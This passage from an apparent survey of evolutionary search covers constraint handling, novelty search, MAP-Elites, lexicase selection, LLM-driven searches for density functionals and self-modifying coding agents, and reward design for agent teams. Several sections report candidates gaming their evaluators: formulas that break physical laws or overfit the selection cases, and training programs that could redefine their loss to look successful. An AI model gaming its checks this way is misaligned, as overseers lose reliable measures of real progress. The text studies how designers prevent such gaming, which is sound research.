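*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* is feasible, and *f*ₘₐₓ + Σ ⟨*g*ⱼ(*x*)⟩ otherwise

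where *f*ₘₐₓ is the cost of the worst feasible candidate in the current population, or zero if there is none. The algorithm never has to trade cost against violation. It doesn't even have to work out the cost of an infeasible candidate, which saves time when the evaluator is a slow simulator.

The table applies these methods to four imaginary delivery robots. A robot's cost is the time it takes, and its violation is how far it strays into a forbidden area. The robot with the lowest number in each column ranks best.

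| Robot | Minutes | Metres into forbidden area | Penalty, *R* = 1 | Penalty, *R* = 100 | Deb's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| B | 7 | 0.1 | 7.01 | **8** | 12.1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | **5** | 104 | 13 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With the small penalty, the robot that trespasses most scores best, and even with the larger one, a robot that trespasses slightly scores best. Deb's rules rank A first, but they also rank the slow robot D above B, which is much faster and only 10 cm out of bounds.

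On the welded beam, 28 of 50 runs with Deb's rules came within 1 per cent of the best known cost, using no more evaluations than before. With extra mutation and longer runs, all 50 came within 0.1 per cent. But Deb's new algorithm also stored each dimension as a real number instead of a string of bits, and it used niching, which preserves differences among the feasible candidates. When Deb combined the new rules with the old bit strings, no run came within 50 per cent of the best known cost, so the rules alone don't explain the improvement. The rules give the first feasible candidate the same overwhelming advantage as a large penalty does. Zhou and He showed in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems* that a penalty with a suitably chosen weight gives the same result as a feasible-first rule in every pairwise comparison.

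*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) adds randomness to the ranking. Its algorithm sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in the list. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective value goes first. Otherwise, the algorithm compares them by objective value with probability *P* and by constraint violation with probability 1 − *P*. Setting *P* to 0 reproduces Deb's order, and setting it to 1 ignores the constraints. With *P* slightly below one half, robot D would usually beat B and C, but both would win often enough to keep some descendants in the population. C would have the same chance as B against D, even though it strays ten times as far. On 13 benchmark problems, Runarsson and Yao found that a suitable ranking could improve the search without special mutation operators.

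### Why some violators are worth keeping

Imagine a walking robot that has to cross a room with a pipe running through it. Robots with legs under 30 cm fit beneath the pipe, robots with legs over 60 cm can step over it, and all the others hit it. Robots with long legs are faster, but each mutation changes leg length by at most 5 cm. If the designer discards every robot that hits the pipe, a population that starts with short legs will never reach the fast designs. If some of the colliding robots survive for a few generations, their descendants may evolve legs long enough to step over the pipe.

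A second reason is that the best solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow. For example, the cheapest acceptable beam is only just strong enough. In one of Deb's test problems, the best solution sits exactly at the limit of six of the eight constraints. A search that keeps candidates on both sides of the limit can approach that limit from either direction.

One way to protect candidates that violate the constraints is to keep them in a separate population. The algorithm ranks feasible candidates by fitness and infeasible ones only by how little they violate the constraints, and each child joins the population it qualifies for. Infeasible candidates never compete with feasible ones, and those close to the limit keep supplying the feasible population with new variants. This would not solve the pipe problem straight away, because selection for smaller violations would push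 robots with 40 cm legs back towards 30 cm. But the same selection would push any that drifted past 45 cm towards 60 cm.

Keeping violators can also waste effort. If short legs were the faster design, every evaluation of a robot that hit the pipe would be wasted. An earlier theoretical analysis of two simple problems had concluded that infeasible candidates can help or hinder, depending on the fitness landscape. *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) re-examined the question with experiments and new mathematics. It found that the important effect was on the probability of ever finding the best solution, not on how the running time grew. This fits the pipe example, where a search that discards violators can't find long legs at all. The paper reports even better results from treating the constraint as a separate goal alongside the original one,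 much as in Pareto selection.

All of this assumes that a violation during the search is harmless, which is usually true in a simulator. On a tokamak, a controller that overstrains the coils may break the machine while it is being evaluated.

### Removing options from the search

After the physicists complained, the tokamak team removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it. The new controller needed no penalty because it could not use the coils, and it managed the plasma without straining the machine.

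Another option is to repair a candidate that breaks a rule. In the knapsack problem, the algorithm must choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit, and it can repair an overweight selection by removing items. In *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, He, Zhou and Yao showed that repair was more efficient than penalties on this problem, under both a tight limit and a looser one. They took this as support for the principle that constraint handling should use knowledge of the problem. Repair depends on such knowledge, and it is much less obvious how to repair a neural network that drives a robot into people than how to lighten a knapsack.

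### One search with three sets of constraints

*Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (Duston, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search run without constraints, with physical constraints, and with an additional technical constraint. The search evolved a formula, not an agent, although language-model agents proposed and coded the changes. The study is useful here because the constraints were explicit and the researchers examined how the winning formulas broke them.

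Chemists use density functional theory to calculate a molecule's energy from how its electrons are spread out. The calculation needs an approximate formula for one part of the electrons' interaction, the exchange-correlation energy. Researchers have proposed more than 200 such formulas. The search started from one of the best, ωB97M-V.

In each round, a language model planned a change to an existing formula, wrote the code for it, and then recorded why the change had worked or failed. A program fitted the new formula's numerical parameters to training data and measured the formula's error on a separate validation set. The formulas evolved in four populations that occasionally exchanged their best members. The algorithm picked a parent at random, regardless of score, 80 per cent of the time.

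The evaluator could make four checks:

- Swapping the labels of the two kinds of electron spin must not change the energy.
- In a gas of evenly spread electrons, the exchange part must match its known value to within 0.5 per cent.
- Stretching or shrinking the whole electron cloud must not change a certain factor in the exchange part.
- Calculating on a finer grid of points must change the energies of 18 atoms by less than 0.015 kilocalories per mole.

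The first three come from physics. The fourth is technical, and keeps the formula practical to use. The score was

Score = (3.45 / error) × 0.9ⁿ

where the error is in kilocalories per mole and *n* is the number of failed checks. The 3.45 was an arbitrary target, about 15 per cent below the starting formula's validation error of 4.02.

A formula with an error of 4.0 that passes every check scores 3.45/4.0 = 0.8625. A formula with an error of 3.6 that fails one check scores 3.45/3.6 × 0.9, which is also 0.8625. A 10 per cent reduction in error therefore pays for exactly one violation. Further violations require larger reductions:

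| Failed checks | Multiplier | Error that ties with a fully compliant formula at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.62 |

The penalty effectively became stricter as the search found better formulas. Once a formula with no penalty reached an error of 3.65, a formula with one violation needed an error below 3.29 to beat it, and no formula in the study came close to that.

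The score counts failed checks but ignores how badly a formula fails them, so it gives no credit for almost passing. The written diagnoses made up for this. In the search that enforced all four checks, a formula from round 8 reduced the validation error from 4.40 to 4.34 but failed the electron-gas check. The record listed the new term in the exchange part as the cause. A descendant in round 80 dropped that term from the exchange part and passed all four checks. Its error rose to 4.54, but its score, calculated as above, rose from about 0.72 to 0.76. This line led to the search's best formula. The winner of the search with physical constraints also had an ancestor that failed the electron-gas check, in round 18. If Duston and colleagues had discarded formulas that failed a check, both winners would have lost an ancestor.

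The next table shows the best formula from each search that used ByteDance's Seed 2.0 model. The total error covers the validation and test cases together. The search had already used the validation cases for selection, so the test cases alone give a fairer comparison.

| Formula | Total error | Error on test cases alone | Checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting formula | 4.07 | 3.64 | – |
| No constraints | 3.81 | 3.49 | All four |
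| Physical constraints | 3.70 | 3.41 | Grid only |
| Physical and grid constraints | 3.83 | 3.44 | None |

The top-scoring formula from the unconstrained search failed the checks by wide margins. One of its terms changed sign when the spin labels were swapped, so the energy of some molecules depended on which spin was given which label. The fitting process kept this term because it reduced the error on molecules such as oxygen. Another part of the formula used differences between neighbouring grid points, so its results changed with the grid, by up to 0.100 kilocalories per mole. Every top-scoring formula in that search failed at least three of the four checks.

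The table includes too few runs to show that physical constraints improve accuracy or that the grid constraint then reverses part of the improvement. Duston and colleagues compare the best formula from each setting and don't report how much results would vary across repeated searches. When they replaced Seed 2.0 with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the total error under physical constraints rose from 3.70 to 3.90, a bigger change than any between the three constraint settings. The errors are also based on electron densities calculated with the starting formula, and may change when the densities are recalculated with each new formula. An earlier evolved formula, GAS22, had a lower error on the test cases (3.19) than any of the new ones.

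The results show that a search of this kind can satisfy all four checks and still improve on a very good human design. They give no evidence that a solution with low error will also make physical sense, since the unconstrained search found a low-error solution that did not.

Constraints did not stop every kind of gaming. Duston and colleagues ran another search with a single population that drew most of its parents from the top scorers. It produced the lowest validation error, 3.64, but its error on the test cases was 4.09, much worse than the starting formula's. The winning formula had 65 parameters, of which 61 were copied from its parent and only four were fitted. Extending the fully constrained search from 400 to 800 rounds also made validation results slightly better and test results substantially worse. These formulas had adapted to the cases used for selection, which constraints based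 on physical laws do not prevent.

### When a constraint removes good candidates too

A formula whose energies depend on the names of the spins is wrong however well it scores, so the spin constraint excludes only bad formulas. The grid constraint, however, can exclude a formula that is physically sound but needs a finer grid, and therefore more computing time. The formula with the lowest total error in the study failed this check, and a chemist who can spare the computing time might still want it.

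Some restrictions help even though they exclude many good candidates. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system called FunSearch was used to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with *n* coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (lines can wrap around the edges of the grid). FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed piece of code then added the points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. Every set built this way was valid, so the fitness function did not need a penalty for invalid sets.

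Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as *n* increases. A growth rate of 2.2 means their size increases roughly like 2.2ⁿ. The best proven lower bound on this rate was 2.2180. Romera-Paredes and colleagues first searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and raised the bound to 2.2184. When they read the winning program, they noticed it treated certain coordinates interchangeably. They restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first.

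The restriction made the search space much smaller, which let FunSearch handle problems with 24 coordinates, up from 12 in its first discovery. But it also ruled out every valid set without the symmetry, including any that might have been larger. Nobody knows how much better the excluded sets might have been, because the proven upper bound was 2.756, far above anything the search had reached.

The same work also includes a case where searching without a restriction gave a better result. Earlier methods built cap sets with eight coordinates from smaller ones. Without that restriction, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs did so. The restriction to symmetric sets had the advantage of being based on a successful solution that the freer search had already found.

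In other cases, designers deliberately give up possible inventions to prevent cheating. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) built an environment around the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a given loss, or prediction error, as fast as possible. Language models rewrote the training program, and an evolutionary process selected among the results. A program that redefined the loss could appear to succeed without learning anything, so the environment replaced each program's loss function with its own. It also fixed the training and validation data and the length of the validation sequences, and stopped programs from changing the rules about which words the model could see.

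Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out innovations in how the loss is calculated, but they considered the restriction worthwhile. The search still reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly by storing some of the network's numbers at lower precision. They suggest that a future version could accept any loss function equivalent to the original. This would allow faster code for the same calculation, but not a different loss that trains the model better. To allow that too, a designer could let the search change the training loss and fix only the loss used for the final measurement.

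A rule meant to save time can also exclude solutions. Simulations of walking robots commonly end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, on the assumption that it has fallen and won't make further progress. According to Dharna and colleagues, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this cut-off while searching for as many gaits as possible for a two-legged robot. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. This gait is useless for a robot that has to carry a tray, so in that case the cut-off excludes nothing of value. But the gait might suit a robot with damaged feet, like the elbow-walking of Cully's six-legged robot.

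These examples suggest that a constraint on the harm itself excludes fewer good candidates than a constraint on the means of causing it. The tokamak team removed the auxiliary coils, which excluded gentle uses of them along with the damaging ones. A limit on mechanical strain would have allowed the gentle uses. But removing the coils was safer, because a strain limit would have required a reliable way to calculate the strain during training, and the controller might have exploited any error in the calculation, as evolving programs often do with their evaluators.

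Even a well-chosen constraint can let unacceptable solutions through if its test covers too few cases. Duston and colleagues checked spin symmetry on one oxygen molecule and scaling on one water molecule at three sizes, so a formula could pass both tests and still fail in other cases. This is one reason some researchers would like proofs, rather than tests, for agents that keep changing after release.

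It also matters when the constraint applies. If only the finished product has to be feasible, the search can pass through infeasible ancestors, as it did for both of the constrained formulas. If every trial has to be feasible, as on a real tokamak, the search must find a route that stays within the constraints throughout, and a penalty doesn't help it find one. Minimal-criterion novelty search is meant to find such a route by letting any candidate reproduce if it meets the constraints and behaves in a new way.

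## Keeping the search inventive with novelty and diversity

Constraints can remove bad solutions, but they can't help a search that is stuck on a mediocre one. A search can get stuck even when the score measures exactly what the designer wants. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. Researchers call a problem deceptive when following higher fitness leads away from the best solution.

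Mazes are the standard test. Suppose the goal is 10 metres due north of a robot's starting point. A corridor runs north from the start but ends at a wall just short of the goal, and the only route to the goal starts by heading east. If fitness is closeness to the goal at the end of the trial, the robots that drive into the dead end score best, and selection removes the ones that wander east, even though they are the stepping stones to a solution.

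### Scoring novelty

Lehman and Stanley's answer was novelty search, which rewards new behaviour and ignores progress. The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour. For the maze, they used the position where the robot stops. The novelty of a candidate *x* is then its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of *x* among the current population and an archive of past candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold when it first appears.

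In the imaginary maze, let the start be at (0, 0) and the goal at (0, 10), in metres east and north. Suppose earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) near the start, and at (0, 8), (0, 9) and (1, 9) in the dead end. With *k* = 3, three new robots score as follows:

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to goal | Distances to the three nearest behaviours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the dead end | (1, 8) | 2.2 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.1 |
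| B, near the start | (1, 1) | 9.1 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.1 |
| C, in the eastern corridor | (6, 0) | 11.7 | 5, 6, 6.1 | 5.7 |

Scoring by novelty instead of closeness to the goal moves C from last place to far ahead of the others, and ranks A, the closest to the goal, no higher than B, which hardly moved. The reward for going east also shrinks as more robots do it. Once C is in the archive, a robot that stops a metre north of where C stopped scores 4.0, so selection keeps favouring robots that end up somewhere new.

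### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that showed the general direction of the goal. The NEAT algorithm evolved the robot's controller, starting with small neural networks and gradually adding to them. The researchers ran NEAT with each of three scores: closeness to the goal, novelty, and a random number.

In their hard maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in three runs and assigning random scores succeeded in four, so rewarding closeness worked no better than chance. In an easier maze, both novelty search and rewarding closeness succeeded every time, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for rewarding closeness.

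They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. When fitness was the distance walked, more than 40 per cent of runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forwards and falling scored higher than a clumsy first attempt at walking. Novelty search first rewarded new ways of falling. Once those ran out, staying upright was the easiest way to do something new. Robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for those evolved for distance, and the best walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8.

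Later studies repeated the maze experiment with other algorithms and harder mazes. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova et al., 2022) used a simpler robot and a fixed-size neural network. It also tested scattering rewards around the maze at random and giving each one only to the first robot to reach it. This "sugar search" encourages robots to spread out without a measure of novelty.

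Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, kept NEAT but rewarded robots for stopping in unexpected places. Their algorithm sorts each generation's stopping points into clusters, and extends each cluster's latest movement in a straight line to predict where it will go next. A robot's score is its distance from the nearest predictions. For example, if a cluster's centre moved from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the algorithm predicts (6, 0). Robot C would score 0 for stopping there, despite its high novelty. A robot that went back to (2, 0) would score 4, although others had been there before.

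The table shows how many runs solved each maze:

| Study | Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley | Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | – |
| Herel and colleagues | Hard | 0 of 50 | 23 of 50 | Sugar: 35 of 50 |
| Herel and colleagues | Super-hard | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 | Sugar: 24 of 50 |
| Gravina and colleagues | Very hard | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 | Surprise: 99 of 100 |
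| Gravina and colleagues | Extremely hard | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 | Surprise: 67 of 100 |

Rewarding closeness fails consistently across replications. Novelty search's success rate is less stable, and fell from 98 to 46 per cent on the same map when the robot and the algorithm changed. The difference between sugar and novelty in the super-hard maze was not statistically significant. Surprise search seemed to benefit from its predictions. When Gravina and colleagues measured distance from the current clusters instead of the predicted ones, the method solved the very hard maze 88 times and the extremely hard one 39 times. They suspect that surprise search does well because it lets robots return to old places with new controllers, but they had no direct evidence for this.

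People designed all of these mazes to be deceptive, so novelty search should do best on them. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes at random and ran each method 50 times on each. Novelty search succeeded more often than selecting for closeness on 40 per cent of the random mazes and less often on 15 per cent, and the two tied on the rest. This advantage is clear, but much smaller than on the hard maze.

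### Where novelty search fails

Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved it in only five of 100 runs. A robot could always do something new by stopping at a different spot outside, without getting any better at steering around walls. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with two successes.

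Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described, though it tolerated some crude descriptions. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The search still worked, but took about three times as long. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route instead of one made no significant difference. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. This treats a robot in the dead end and a robot on the right route as identical if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can miss the stepping stone.

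Describing a robot's behaviour by where it stops works well partly because it suits the task. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to stop, and the goal is one of them, so a search that keeps reaching new places will probably get there. Describing robots by how often they turned left would give no such assurance. In this sense, novelty search keeps some information about the objective in its description of behaviour. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018), in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, say that diversity alone is not enough when the space has no bounds or the description is unrelated to the desired behaviour.

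Even in a suitable space, most new behaviours are useless. After a robot has reached the goal, novelty search keeps producing robots that stop in slightly different places, without selecting for speed or precision. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. New behaviours can also be harmful, and novelty search would reward a household robot as much for a new way of breaking a vase as for a new way of going round it.

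### Requiring a minimum standard

One remedy is minimal-criterion novelty search, which rewards novelty only in candidates that pass a basic test. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce to continue their line. In the maze with missing walls, the test could be whether the robot stops inside the original outline, so a robot that drove off into empty space would get no reward.

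Some early candidates must be able to pass the test, or the bootstrap problem returns. Constrained novelty search handles this by keeping candidates that fail it in a separate population, as some constraint-handling methods do. Gravina and colleagues describe a surprise-based version that designed weapons for a game, rewarding unexpected ones only if they met limits on balance and effectiveness.

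A minimal criterion controls which candidates reproduce, but the algorithm can only test whether a candidate passes by running it. Each child is one mutation away from a parent that passed, but it may still hit a wall during its trial. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a novelty search never tries a behaviour that hits a wall. That experiment would need a way to predict failures before the trial.

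### Keeping the best of each kind

A minimum standard doesn't push candidates to improve once they meet it. Quality diversity algorithms search for many different kinds of solution and make each one as good as possible. An early example is novelty search with local competition. It rewards a candidate for being novel and for outperforming the candidates that behave most like it, so a good crawler doesn't have to compete with a good runner.

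The best-known quality diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, present as a way to map how good solutions are distributed across a search space. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few dimensions along which solutions should vary. For a robot's body, performance might be speed, and the dimensions might be height and weight. Dividing each dimension into intervals produces a grid of cells, such as "short and light". The algorithm then works as follows:

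1. Generate some random candidates, test them, and put each one in the cell that matches its height and weight. If two belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, with equal chances for all of them, and copy its candidate with a small mutation.
3. Test the copy and find its cell, which may differ from its parent's.
4. If that cell is empty, put the copy there. If not, the faster of the two candidates keeps the place.
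5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose the best tall, heavy robot runs at 9 km/h and the best short, light one at 2 km/h. The search keeps both and gives them equal chances to reproduce. If mutating a medium-sized robot produces a short, light one that runs at 3 km/h, the new robot replaces the 2 km/h one. Improvements can therefore spread from one kind of body to another. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, say this is why searching for all kinds at once is faster than searching for each separately.

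Unlike softer selection, this method could protect controller D, the clumsy first attempt at running that scored 2 metres, but only if the designer had chosen a dimension that separates running from walking. If running and walking fell in the same cell, a faster walker would replace D. Adding dimensions makes this less likely but multiplies the number of cells. With five intervals per dimension, six dimensions give 15,625 cells and twelve give 244 million. Some later versions therefore fix the number of regions in advance.

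### A robot that recovers from damage

Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries without specifying them in advance. The robot's gait depended on 36 numbers. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, with five possible values per foot from 0 to 100 per cent, which gave 15,625 cells. They measured performance by walking speed. Over about two weeks, the search tested 40 million gaits in simulation and filled around 13,000 cells.

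The elbow-walker that Lehman and colleagues describe came from the cell where all six values were 0 per cent. A search for the single fastest gait would have kept it only if it was faster than every ordinary gait, but here it only had to be faster than other gaits that kept the feet off the ground.

When the real robot was damaged, it did not try to work out what had broken. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured how fast it actually went, and then revised its predictions for similar gaits. After one test, and ignoring measurement noise, the revision is

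new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

where similarity runs from 1 for the same gait down to almost 0 for very different ones. Suppose the robot tries a gait that reached 0.30 metres per second in simulation and manages only 0.05. A close relative with a similarity of 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.28 drops to 0.08. A gait with a similarity of 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.25 only drops to about 0.23, so it now looks better. One failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits. The robot also gave some preference to gaits whose speed was still uncertain. It stopped when a tested gait reached at least 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicted.

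The table compares the gaits it settled on with a standard gait designed by hand:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after adaptation (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When damaged, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison here, because its designers had assumed six working legs. A better test of the repertoire is to run the learning method without it. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard version of the same method directly on the 36 numbers, it did not find working controllers.

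The choice of dimensions mattered less than it did in the maze. Cully and colleagues got much the same results when they picked six descriptions of behaviour at random from a list of 63. The robot needed many different good gaits, and many ways of sorting gaits would provide them.

In this experiment, diversity made the robot more reliable. If the designer had kept only the fastest gait, the robot would have been slightly simpler but would have stopped working when it lost a leg.

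### An archive of coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the idea of an archive to agents that write software. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. In practice, most changes can't be proven helpful, so the Darwin version tests each one instead. The language model inside the agents stayed fixed, and evolution altered the code around it, such as the file-editing tools.

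The archive starts with one simple agent. In each iteration, the system picks a parent, which studies the logs of its failed tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the resulting agent on coding tasks. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This requirement works as a minimal criterion because an agent that can't edit code can't produce descendants.

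An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of its working children. A simplified version would divide the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four children would get a weight of 0.10, and one that solves 30 per cent and has none would get 0.30. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection. The system gets its variety by favouring agents with few children, and unlike MAP-Elites, it has no grid and never measures how different two agents are.

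Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. That version always modified its latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change affected every later agent. This shows that it helps to be able to return to earlier agents, but not that it helps to keep weak ones, because the system could also have returned to an earlier agent by always modifying the best one so far. Zhang and colleagues did not include that comparison among their main baselines.

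The better evidence for stepping stones is the ancestry of the winning agent. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but later had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. However, the scores are noisy. For an agent that solves 40 per cent of 60 tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, so a small drop may be due to chance.

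### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, suggest more broadly that searching for a fixed objective may limit what evolution, and even machine learning as a whole, can achieve. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extend the argument to human ambitions. In their view, the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so anyone who judges progress by resemblance will discard them. The more distant the goal, the harder the stepping stones are to predict. For example, jazz and blues led to rock and roll in the 1940s, although nobody had been trying to invent it.

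Their most striking evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a small set of variants. Users could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of pictures became a convincing skull after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that researchers made that skull the objective, using the same evolutionary algorithm and rewarding similarity to it. None of 20 runs reproduced the skull, although each lasted 30,000 generations.

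This is strong evidence that similarity to a distant target can be a bad guide. It's weaker evidence for doing without objectives, because the users had not set out to draw a skull. They found one of many recognisable pictures the system could produce, and the automated runs then had to find that particular one. Nobody showed that a new group of users would arrive at the same skull. Searching as the users did suits someone who would be happy with any interesting picture, but not a designer who needs a robot to deliver medicine.

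Some ambitious objectives have also been reached by pursuing them directly. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with winning as its objective. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind as saying that the program rediscovered corner patterns people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. Self-play may have made this objective less deceptive than most, because the opponent was always about as strong as the learner and the next improvement was always within reach.

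Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective, arguing that objectives are one source of guidance among several. Woolley and Stanley added human judgement with a system in which a person looked at a few robots' behaviours, picked the promising ones, and could then ask for a short burst of novelty search or ordinary optimisation. The person's choices guided the search in a way that would have been hard to express as a score. The system solved the deceptive mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

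### Splitting the objective instead of abandoning it

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) argue in *Objectives Are All You Need* that the trouble may come from adding everything up into a single number. They split one objective into many and choose parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, this method puts the objectives in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left.

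One of their tests was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the board's 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before it breaks a rule. The problem is deceptive because a tour that covers 63 squares may look nothing like one that covers all 64. They split the score by area of the board. The next table shows four imaginary tours, scored by quarter of the board.

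| Tour | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 52 | 50% |
| Q | 13 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 48 | 0% |
| R | 16 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 30 | 25% |
| S | 4 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 31 | 25% |

Selecting by total score would always pick P. Lexicase selection picks R whenever the first quarter is considered first, and S whenever the fourth is. Q has the second-highest total but is never a parent, because P beats it in every quarter. The method so keeps specialists and drops near-copies of the leader, without measuring how different any two tours are.

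Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, which sorted the knight's tours by the square where they ended. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours. It also found the best solution faster in a deceptive maze, where they split the robot's progress towards the goal by region. A robot that took the long way round could then be the best in some region even if its total was poor. In a second version of the maze, where the aim was to reach as many places as possible using little energy, the quality diversity method generally explored more. They ran each method ten times, on only a few tasks.

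So a search can escape deception without a novelty score or a grid of behaviours, at least in these cases, but the designer still has to decide how to split the objective. In the maze, lexicase selection used the robot's position at each step to assign its progress to a region. MAP-Elites also used the robot's position, as its description of behaviour. Both methods relied on the designer knowing to vary location.

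## Rewarding single agents so that the whole system does well

When several agents share a task, the designer measures the success of the whole team but has to select individual agents. Suppose a team of rovers is exploring a planet to collect as much data as possible. If each rover's fitness is the data it records itself, they may all drive to the richest site and record the same thing. If each rover's fitness is the team's total, a rover that was stuck all day gets the same score as the one that made the best observations.

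*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes a designer who has a global objective, *G*, and must give each agent a local objective so that *G* is high when the agents do well on their own objectives. A bad choice can lead to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible decisions leave everyone worse off. Governments try to prevent this by changing people's incentives, for example with anti-trust laws. Wolpert and Tumer point out that designers of artificial agents have more freedom, because their agents have no existing interests to work around.

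### Alignment and learnability

Let *z* stand for what all the agents do. A local objective *g*ᵢ for agent *i* is aligned with *G* (or "factored", in the original papers) if, for every *z* and *z*′ that differ only in agent *i*'s part,

*g*ᵢ(*z*) ≥ *g*ᵢ(*z*′) if and only if *G*(*z*) ≥ *G*(*z*′)

Agent *i*'s objective is aligned if, when that agent alone changes its behaviour, its own score rises exactly when the system's score, *G*, rises. The simplest aligned objective is *G* itself, given to every agent.

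The trouble with *G* is that it also responds to everyone else. Learnability measures how far an agent's score depends on its own actions:

λᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ *g*ᵢ‖ / ‖∇₋ᵢ *g*ᵢ‖

The numerator is the score's sensitivity to small changes in agent *i*'s actions, and the denominator is the score's sensitivity to changes in all the other agents' actions. If 100 agents make separate contributions that add up to *G*, the learnability of *G* is 1/√99, or about 0.1. Changes in the other 99 agents can therefore easily mask the effect of a useful mutation in one agent.

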